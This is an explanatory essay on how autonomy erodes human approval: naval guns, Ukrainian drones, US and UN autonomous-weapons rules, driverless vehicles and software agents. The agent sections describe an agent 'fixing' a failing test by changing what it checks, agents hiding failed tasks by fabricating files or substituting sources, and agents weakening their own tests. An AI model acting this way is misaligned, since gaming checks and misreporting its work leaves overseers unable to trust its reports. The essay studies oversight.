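The managers of the patrol site can take months to decide what their drone may do without approval. A warship's captain must make the same decision about a gun before a missile appears, because the crew will then have only seconds to respond. Navies therefore stopped requiring human approval for every shot decades ago. Armies are now extending this arrangement to weapons that travel, attack and may lose contact with their supervisors.

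### Automatic fire at sea

The US Navy introduced Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, in 1980. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds. The patrol drone's operator needed 11 seconds to stop one detour. No sailor could reliably approve each burst within five seconds, so the crew switch the gun to automatic when they expect an attack. After that, they can only stop it.

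Aegis, which entered service on US cruisers in 1983, works at longer range and follows many aircraft and missiles at once. Its crew choose beforehand whether it recommends a target, prepares a launch and waits for a person to approve it, or fires by itself at anything that meets conditions they have entered. The crew can therefore be in the loop for aircraft and on the loop for fast missiles at the same time.

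Warships have been hit both when a Phalanx gun's automatic mode was off and when it was on. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles struck the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In February 1991, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at a cloud of decoy strips from the battleship USS Missouri, and a few rounds hit the battleship. Human approval also failed in July 1988, when the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes authorised the missiles that destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

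Even so, a ship makes supervision about as easy as it can be. The sea around it is mostly empty, and very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship just above the waves at 300 metres a second. The target is unmanned. A short cable connects the crew to the gun, so an enemy can't jam the stop command, and the crew can switch the gun off when a friendly helicopter approaches. A fixed site on land shares some of these advantages, though crowded airspace can cancel them, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

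An attacking weapon has almost none of them. It flies to places its operator hasn't seen, where a lorry full of ammunition may look just like one full of vegetables, and a stop command has to reach it by radio. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. A Phalanx crew don't know which missile their weapon will strike either, but they know the missile will be heading towards them.

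### What removes the approval

Operators can't approve an engagement when the time to intervene runs out before they can respond. Often they can't veto a single burst in time either, so a sailor supervises how Phalanx behaves over minutes.

If a drone needs its operator's approval in the last kilometre but jamming cuts its video link two kilometres from the target, it has to turn back, crash or carry on by itself. A designer who wants it to hit something will let it carry on, but the same jammer also blocks the stop command. As with the patrol drone's lost link, the operator is then out of the loop, and she controls the drone only through what she chose beforehand, such as the target, the search area and the time after which it must give up. Another answer to jamming is to control the drone through an optical fibre that it trails behind it, as both armies in Ukraine do. A radio jammer can't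 affect the fibre, so the pilot can keep control to the end unless it snaps.

A shortage of operators is also moving weapons toward supervision, but more slowly. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week to a Russian unit that hunts them. Frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some are as low as 30 per cent. A commander with half the pilots can fly half the drones, or can give each pilot several drones and let the drones do more between instructions, in which case the fan-out calculation applies here too.

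Large numbers of drones have the same effect even where there is no staff shortage. According to The Cipher Brief, a one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. A defender facing a hundred drones at once has too many decisions to make one by one, even though each might be easy.

The choice of remedy depends on whether attacking weapons are too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve each interception. A defence against missiles in their last seconds must be able to fire within fractions of a second. The Cipher Brief argues that the same is true of massed drones, but a propeller-driven attack drone flying at about 180 kilometres an hour needs more than three minutes to cover 10 kilometres. One operator could easily approve one interception in that time. She couldn't approve a hundred separately, but she might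 approve them all with one command ("anything slower than 250 km/h, inside this box, for the next ten minutes") and keep watching. That would still be supervision, but a person would decide about each raid, which wouldn't happen if the system were switched on for the whole winter.

### What Ukraine's machines decide

More than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed in Ukraine by the end of 2025 fell to drones, according to Ukrainian officials whom The Cipher Brief cites. Readers sometimes take figures like this as a measure of autonomy, which they aren't. A person can steer a drone by hand all the way to its target. It is more useful to separate what the software does from what is left to the person:

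| System | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation aids | Keep the drone on course under jamming and avoid collisions | Chooses the mission and target |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the drone over the last stretch | Picks the target beforehand |
| Avengers | Finds up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video | Validates targets and allocates weapons |
| Octopus interceptor | Detects and destroys incoming drones | Sets the rules and supervises |
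| Armed ground robots | Carry out little of the fighting alone | Controls them from a safe distance |

Only Octopus, as described, selects what to destroy. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine and that most autonomy there is used for navigation, collision avoidance and terminal guidance. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that experts told the German news agency DPA there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing the Guardian, reports that a Brazilian delegate at the UN talks said such weapons are already in use and that rules are late. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since an interceptor that destroys a drone isn't lethal in the ordinary sense. The rest is hard to settle from outside, because a strike looks the same on video whether a person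 or a program selected the target.

The evidence about these systems also varies in quality. Ukrainian officials stress that Avengers filters targets and doesn't replace human judgment, which describes how people ought to use it. The account of Octopus describes what its designers intended and gives no count of interceptions or mistakes. The ground robots have the most specific record. Late in 2025 they held front-line positions for 45 days, with people reloading them every 48 hours. Officials called this a first in modern warfare, but the robots succeeded under remote control.

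Plans go further than current practice. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield" (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles). The near-term aim is to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate aim is full autonomy. According to RBC-Ukraine, experts say that operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, while a person still decides whether to strike. Those forecasts come from companies with products to sell, and a promise about who will decide to strike becomes harder to keep under jamming or a staff shortage.

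### Approval in name

The Cipher Brief mainly argues that armies may keep requiring human approval after losing the conditions that made it worthwhile. If software proposes more targets than people can examine, reviewers will start to "rubber-stamp" them. The article says this has already happened in Gaza.

The Avengers figure of 12,000 detections a week works out to one every 50 seconds, day and night. If a proper check takes two minutes, ten people working 40-hour weeks could check every detection. If it takes half an hour, because somebody has to find out who else uses the building, the job needs 150 people. The volume alone therefore doesn't prove that approval is only nominal. To judge that, an outsider would also need to know how long a check takes, how many of the detections anyone proposes to attack, and how many trained people are on shift.

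In the war with Iran, the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to the Guardian's account in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that an Anthropic chatbot helped American planners find nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one target every minute and a half, but planners may have studied some of them for months and others for seconds. The dangerous cases would be the targets that software found that morning, and the total doesn't separate them from the rest.

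Still, the worry is sound. People in the drone-strike experiments often deferred to random advice when their own evidence was weak, and an analyst with 50 seconds has weak evidence in nearly every case. Her approval also changes how others behave. A commander may skip a check on a target marked "approved by a human" that he would have made if it were marked "proposed by software".

Even a hurried approval is a safeguard, because the weapon does not attack if an exhausted team stops answering. Suppose, with invented figures, that software proposes 70 targets an hour and a team can properly examine 20. If the team refuses to hurry, the other 50 targets wait when the weapons need approval, but are attacked unexamined when the weapons need only supervision. In air defence, waiting can be the more dangerous default, because an incoming drone that nobody engages may hit a block of flats. The Cipher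 Brief accordingly recommends approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and supervised autonomy for massed attacks on a defender. That division is sensible, though an army under pressure will be inclined to describe many of its own attacks as defence.

### The terms of Directive 3000.09

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can monitor and halt, so Phalanx in its automatic mode is officially an autonomous weapon in the US.

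A weapon's designers must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person in the loop, although many people read it that way. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. The judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a captain who decides to switch on an automatic gun may have exercised that judgment for every shot that follows.

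Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Some operator-supervised weapons don't need it at all, and the Pentagon widened that group in 2023. The Department of Defense version of 2012 gives the comparison:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
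|---|---|---|
| Name | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Targets | Anything except people | Equipment only ("materiel") |
| Sites | Static defence of manned installations | The same, including by a weapon located elsewhere on a network |
| Crewed vehicles and ships | Defence from on board | Defence from on board or over a network |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not included | Included |

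For sites and crewed vehicles, the weapon must engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". This description fits Phalanx and Aegis closely, although the Pentagon names no weapon. It also makes two of the four pressures, speed and number, part of policy.

The clause on uncrewed vehicles omits the words about time-critical or saturation attacks. It is also harder to justify than letting a ship's gun fire without approval to save sailors' lives, since nobody dies when an enemy destroys an uncrewed vehicle. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, provided that it defends itself against equipment and not people. Such a robot could presumably meet a vehicle with a driver and treat it as equipment because nobody had checked inside.

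The Pentagon also requires all these weapons to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a display that shows the system's status and makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from the operator, but under jamming it can only end the engagement. The 2012 version of the rules was more explicit that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets by itself after losing its link. No rule sets a minimum decision time or a maximum number of weapons per operator, though these determine whether supervision works.

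Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator", though the Pentagon still defines an operator as a person. More importantly, the group asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. A law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### American and British plans

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 directive to reflect the rapid development of AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The deadline passed in September. IANS reports that the Pentagon had not released a revision by late that month, so the 2023 wording was still the public rule then. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions.

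In April, the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The planners describe current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating actions, and expect it to evolve towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They add that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

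Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. But the assurance covers only decisions that somebody judges critical, and the doctrine is the better guide to what the planners are preparing for.

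The Pentagon is also building an organisation for autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and each service is to form its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after the proposal, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command with a budget and staff will press for autonomous weapons, but creating one doesn't determine how much those weapons may do on their own.

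One supplier, Anthropic, whose AI tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough, an objection that better software could in principle resolve. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the tools in any way it considered lawful. The company sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot and to label the firm a supply-chain risk. Similarly, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but only once people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

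Britain has long avoided promising that a human will approve every attack. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, human involvement should be appropriate to the context, which can mean real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the British delegate welcomed the new expert text and wanted further work to stay grounded in the law of war, but did not call for a treaty, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

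### The expert text of September 2026

That text came from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements for the preparatory meeting. They include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

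An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what negotiators had in mind. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's characteristics. On a plain reading this would include Phalanx, although the drafters left open the possible exclusion of some systems. They asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed ways to achieve it:

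- limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements;
- a bar on significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- use within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

Because the third item says "or", a weapon that nobody could stop but that shut itself down after ten minutes would have satisfied it, so even this draft didn't require a person on the loop. Most of the control it describes takes place before launch. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that early in 2026 a few participants wanted stronger wording to ensure that people always keep judgement and control.

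According to the Washington Post's account in IANS, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the final text. They removed a provision that would have kept a person in the loop by having people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and a provision on ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch says that references to design, development, explainability and traceability were removed too. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Austria's delegate publicly complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, which supports the outline of the Post's account.

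Each state can interpret the remaining requirement of control and human judgment for itself. Turkey has already done so. Its delegate said, in a statement recorded in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that interpretation, a supervised weapon easily complies, and one that runs alone within preset limits probably does too.

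### Two years to develop an instrument

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled the same day, when Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part. It ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one of the options, Anews reports. The conference chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can still block a binding result in 2028.

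Support for binding rules has grown. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries that wanted new law. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert text, and about 100 backed binding rules in November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In October, 163 states voted for negotiations in the UN General Assembly, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained, including China, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports. Accounts of France and Germany's position conflict. NPR listed them among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the Guardian listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey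 as favoring a non-binding agreement.

Austria gave the clearest reasons for a treaty at the September meeting. Its delegate said that without one, each country would interpret the law of war in its own way, which would weaken the law. The delegate added that more years of discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle in their final week.

Russia answers that existing law already applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts human control as an important element, but would leave the "forms and methods" to states. A state could then call almost any arrangement control, even one in which a person switches a weapon on and stops supervising it. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines, which would be drafted over five years under its plan. It made a similar proposal, for a code of conduct, in 2021. Its targeting doctrine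 suggests why it would not want a prohibition, since its planners expect that they may one day need weapons a treaty would forbid. Diplomats cited by the Guardian nevertheless described the Americans as seeking consensus and the Russians as stalling.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. Its argument starts from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A commander can't do this with a weapon whose effects she can't foresee. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the organisation, told NPR that such systems don't understand context as people do and carry a very high risk of misidentification.

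These proposals would allow more supervised weapons than the phrase "killer robot ban" suggests. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles, for example, does not target people, and its effects are fairly predictable. The US exemption for operator-supervised defence also covers only equipment targets. The serious disagreement is about using supervised weapons to attack, and about whether an outsider should be able to hold a state to its promises.

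States that lose patience could negotiate elsewhere, as others did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. They would probably get stricter rules, but not the signatures of the countries whose weapons worry them most.

### Whom supervised weapons protect

Advocates of autonomy often begin with the soldiers it would save, and the losses among Ukraine's drone pilots make this a serious argument. Distance is what protects pilots, though, and remote control can already provide it. The robots that held a position for 45 days were controlled remotely by people who stayed out of danger. Autonomy adds protection only where the link fails or where there are too few people to run the machines from safety. Those conditions are common in Ukraine, and less so elsewhere.

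The argument that supervision saves civilian lives is strongest in air defence. If people have to approve each interception during a mass attack, some drones will get through and hit homes. In September, Russia's delegate claimed more broadly that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war, but offered no evidence. Some targeting experts hope for the more modest benefit of software that compares a proposed target with public maps and alerts a person to anything odd, such as a school. The NDTV report that mentions this hope also covers a strike on an Iranian primary school beside a naval base. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon was investigating it. Checking targets against maps does not require an autonomous weapon. It would give the person who approves a strike better information, and perhaps a reason to refuse.

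Critics reply that the same technology will spread. The UN human rights office warns that weapons which target people could reach armed groups and criminals, who will not follow the requirement for review by three senior officials. It also doubts that anyone could be held accountable for what the weapons do. Supervision partly addresses the concern about accountability because there is a named operator, but blaming her for a five-second burst would be unfair if she never had time to stop it. It would make more sense to examine earlier decisions, such as who switched the weapon on, where, and for how long.

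Ukraine is better placed than the delegates in Geneva to test the civilian argument. Others could compare the lives saved with the mistakes if Ukraine published how many drones Octopus interceptors had destroyed without individual approval, how often they had pursued something else, and how often a supervisor had stopped one. Ukraine has good military reasons to keep those numbers secret while the war lasts, so governments will probably have to write the rules without them.

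## The same shift in vehicles, aircraft and software agents

In civilian work, the pressure to reduce supervision comes more from wages than from threats such as missiles. A taxi company that puts a person in every driverless car to watch the road still pays a wage for each car, plus the cost of the sensors and software. Autonomy saves labour only if one person can leave several machines unattended most of the time. A firm that wants this saving therefore has to stop requiring approval for each action, and usually has to give up constant watching too.

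### What an unattended machine saves

Suppose a supervisor costs $40 an hour. The figures here are invented.

| Machines per supervisor | Labour cost per machine per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $40 |
| 5 | $8 |
| 20 | $2 |
| 40 | $1 |

Increasing the number of machines per operator from one to five saves $32 an hour per machine. Going from 20 to 40 saves only one dollar, and one more million-dollar accident per million machine-hours, caused by the reduced supervision, would cancel that saving. Lower wage costs alone are therefore a weak reason for very high ratios. Growth is a stronger reason, because a company can often add machines faster than it can train people, especially when the machines are copies of a program.

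Cheng and Cheng (2026) apply the same reasoning to software in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*. Continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation, so they want software to call a person only for particular events, such as an expensive action, low confidence or a legal requirement. A separate service would choose whom to ask, what kind of answer to request and how to reach that person. They call this human-in-the-loop, but the person approves only the actions that trigger a request and is at most on the loop for everything else.

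Cheng and Cheng also suggest that an operator's repeated approval of similar actions may show that the system can safely take them without asking. But these approvals can be as ambiguous as her silence, and if she gave them without looking, the system would then ask her even less often.

### Drivers, pilots and ships' masters

A driver sees the road, feels the brakes and can be hurt in a crash. A remote supervisor gets a picture over a radio link, often after the car has stopped, and has to work out what happened before she can help. Her work is closer to a dispatcher's than a driver's, and she may deal with a different car every minute.

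Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles calls the operator the technical supervisor. She must be able to switch off the automated driving and to approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue by itself. Most of her duties begin when the vehicle signals her, and the law does not require her to watch it constantly. She must respond without delay, but the law sets no time limit in seconds. California sets a 30-second limit, but only for telephone calls from emergency crews.

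These rules do little about a car that makes an error with high confidence and sends no signal. In the Austin school-bus case, the car did request help, and the person who responded gave the wrong answer.

The ordinary US rules for small drones require a pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time and keep it in sight, personally or through an observer. Flying several at once or beyond visual range requires a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond visual range. A company would appoint an operations supervisor, who has overall responsibility for its flights, and flight coordinators, who monitor the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The aircraft would largely fly themselves, and the coordinator would give simple commands instead of steering. This would prevent handling errors by out-of-practice pilots, but the coordinator could not steer around a hazard by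 hand.

At sea, the collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". An officer on the bridge uses her own eyes and ears, while one ashore needs cameras, microphones and a link to carry their signals. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has worked on a code for autonomous ships based on the principle that each ship has a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. It planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032.

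A ship's remote master may have more time to act than a remote driver. On the open ocean, another ship can be visible on radar for half an hour before the two come close. But a large container ship can take ten minutes to stop, so the time to act runs out long before a collision looks imminent. In a crowded harbour, the master could need to act before anything on her screen looks alarming.

### Approving each command or reading a log

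A software agent built on a language model receives a goal, writes a plan and carries it out with tools. It can read files, run programs, fill in web forms and send messages. After each step, it reads the result and chooses what to do next.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges sales tax twice. The agent searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests, edits a third file when one test fails, and continues like this for sixty commands. If she has to approve each command, she gets sixty requests, and the agent waits whenever she is away from her desk. If she has turned on automatic approval, the agent keeps working while a log scrolls past, and she can interrupt it.

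Approval protects the programmer better against a single dangerous command, such as one that deletes a folder. It is less useful against a bad sequence, because each of the sixty commands may look harmless. The agent might "fix" the failing test by changing what it checks, and the request would read only "edit tax_test". A log shows the edit in context, but only after it has happened. Sixty similar requests also cause what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approval then still delays the programmer but gives her little protection.

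### What Claude Code's users do

The most detailed figures on this choice come from Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic makes Claude Code, a programming agent that asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. The company used its own model, Claude, to analyse millions of interactions without letting its researchers read them.

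| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat.

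Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something needs redirecting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical account, saying that these users don't intervene much more often.

Part of the rise may come from the settings. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting, but a user on automatic approval has to interrupt to object. Suppose that people interrupt 21 per cent of turns with automatic approval and 1 per cent without it, however experienced they are. If sessions in both modes have the same number of turns, a group that uses automatic approval in 20 per cent of its sessions will interrupt 5 per cent of turns, and a group that uses it in 40 per cent will interrupt 9 per cent. These invented rates reproduce Anthropic's result even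 though no one becomes more attentive. Such a wide gap between the modes seems unlikely, so the settings probably don't explain the whole rise, but the published averages can't rule that out.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then.

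Users sometimes interrupt Claude without having caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to continue alone. The study has no count of the mistakes that users missed, which is the number a safety engineer would want most.

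Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These stops are useful but have the same weakness as the German rules for cars, since an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake won't ask about it.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The company could not always tell real work from tests, or see whether somebody reviewed the result later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a user can run the program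 to see whether it works, which a lawyer cannot do with a contract from an agent.

### Finding the error in an agent's record

Researchers can test whether people notice an agent's mistakes only if they know what the mistakes are. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser for a person. The system shows a trace consisting of the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

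In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser, but they and the agent together still got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

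In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were two.

The second study used finished tasks, and the question was whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of trace summary by hand and compared them. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with each requirement marked as met or unmet.

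| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Two of every three answers were wrong, so someone who rejected them all unread would have scored about 67 per cent, better than participants did with the flowchart (57 per cent) or the citations (63 per cent). The ranking of the summaries is uncertain because participants saw each one with different tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. An agent can misread a page while following a sensible plan, and a flowchart shows the plan much better than the misreading.

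For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

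| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved people 41 seconds per caught error but did not help them catch more errors. The two additional correct judgments came from participants who no longer rejected right answers. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new display. The display may have encouraged this because it relied on the agent's own account of its work. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. With only 11 misses per display, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain, but designers should worry that confidence rose among people who missed errors.

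These participants had a finished record, one question and several minutes to answer it, yet they missed 11 of the 24 errors with either display. A person who watches a live agent between other jobs has less time. However, the researchers picked tasks that nobody could check from one screenshot, and much of a programmer's work is easier to verify.

### How agents differ from vehicles

Unlike a collision, a change to a file can usually be undone by restoring an old version. Only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. A supervisor of software agents can therefore do much of her work afterwards, provided she notices the problem while the old version still exists.

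Irreversible actions need separate treatment because an agent can carry one out in well under a second, before anyone reading a log could veto it. Suppose an agent issues 500 commands in an hour, and four of them can't be undone. Approving all 500 would take a person the whole hour at about seven seconds each, but a person could consider four requests properly. Recognising those four is difficult, because a command that runs a script may look routine even when the script emails every customer.

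The evidence is also slower to take in. A remote driver can understand a lot from a glance at a camera image, but a software agent's supervisor has to read a log. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word log takes 40 minutes to read, and an agent might produce it in ten. Reading everything is impractical when there are many agents. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. That figure is not a staffing ratio, because it doesn't include how many people were responsible for the agents or how much supervision each one needed. But if each agent wrote only one word a second (an invented rate), it would take about 7,000 people reading continuously to keep up.

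The agent also writes much of the log itself. A remote driver can be misled by a dirty lens, but she doesn't have to rely on the car's own description of its journey. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating a file or substituting another source. Any supervisor needs independent evidence, which for an agent could be the files themselves or the raw record of commands.

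Many programmers leave this checking to software. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, examined fifty published "loops", reusable instructions that start an agent, check its result and determine whether it should continue. In 35, the main check was an automatic test or rule that could run immediately. Another 11 relied on a language model's judgment, three on slower evidence such as the results of a deployment, and one on a person. The catalogue shows what people publish, not what companies use, and somebody may still read the final result. Automatic checks are fast and not subject to fatigue, but they cover only what their author thought to test, and an agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them.

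Vehicles usually have some recognised way to stop. A car can pull over, a drone can land and a ship can often slow down or anchor. These moves can fail, as happened with Waymo's stopped cars in San Francisco, but operators know what they are. Software agents have no common equivalent. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some customers may have two records and others none. Programs the agent started may also keep running. A safe stop for this task might involve finishing the current record, then cancelling the scheduled jobs, then withdrawing the agent's passwords. An agent that buys train tickets would need a different procedure, so a designer has to work one out for each kind of task.

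### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that it does. They add a feedback loop to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. As people tire of approval requests, they approve more and examine less. Developers may then treat those approvals as successes and train the next agent on them, which favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Older automation lacks this last step, because an autopilot doesn't learn what its pilot will overlook.

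The individual steps are plausible, but most of the evidence comes from activities other than supervision. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite a more relevant case, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. None of this evidence comes from tracking supervisors of agents over months to see whether they catch fewer errors. The exposure is certainly large, since a later analysis by Anthropic, with data up to April 2026, puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

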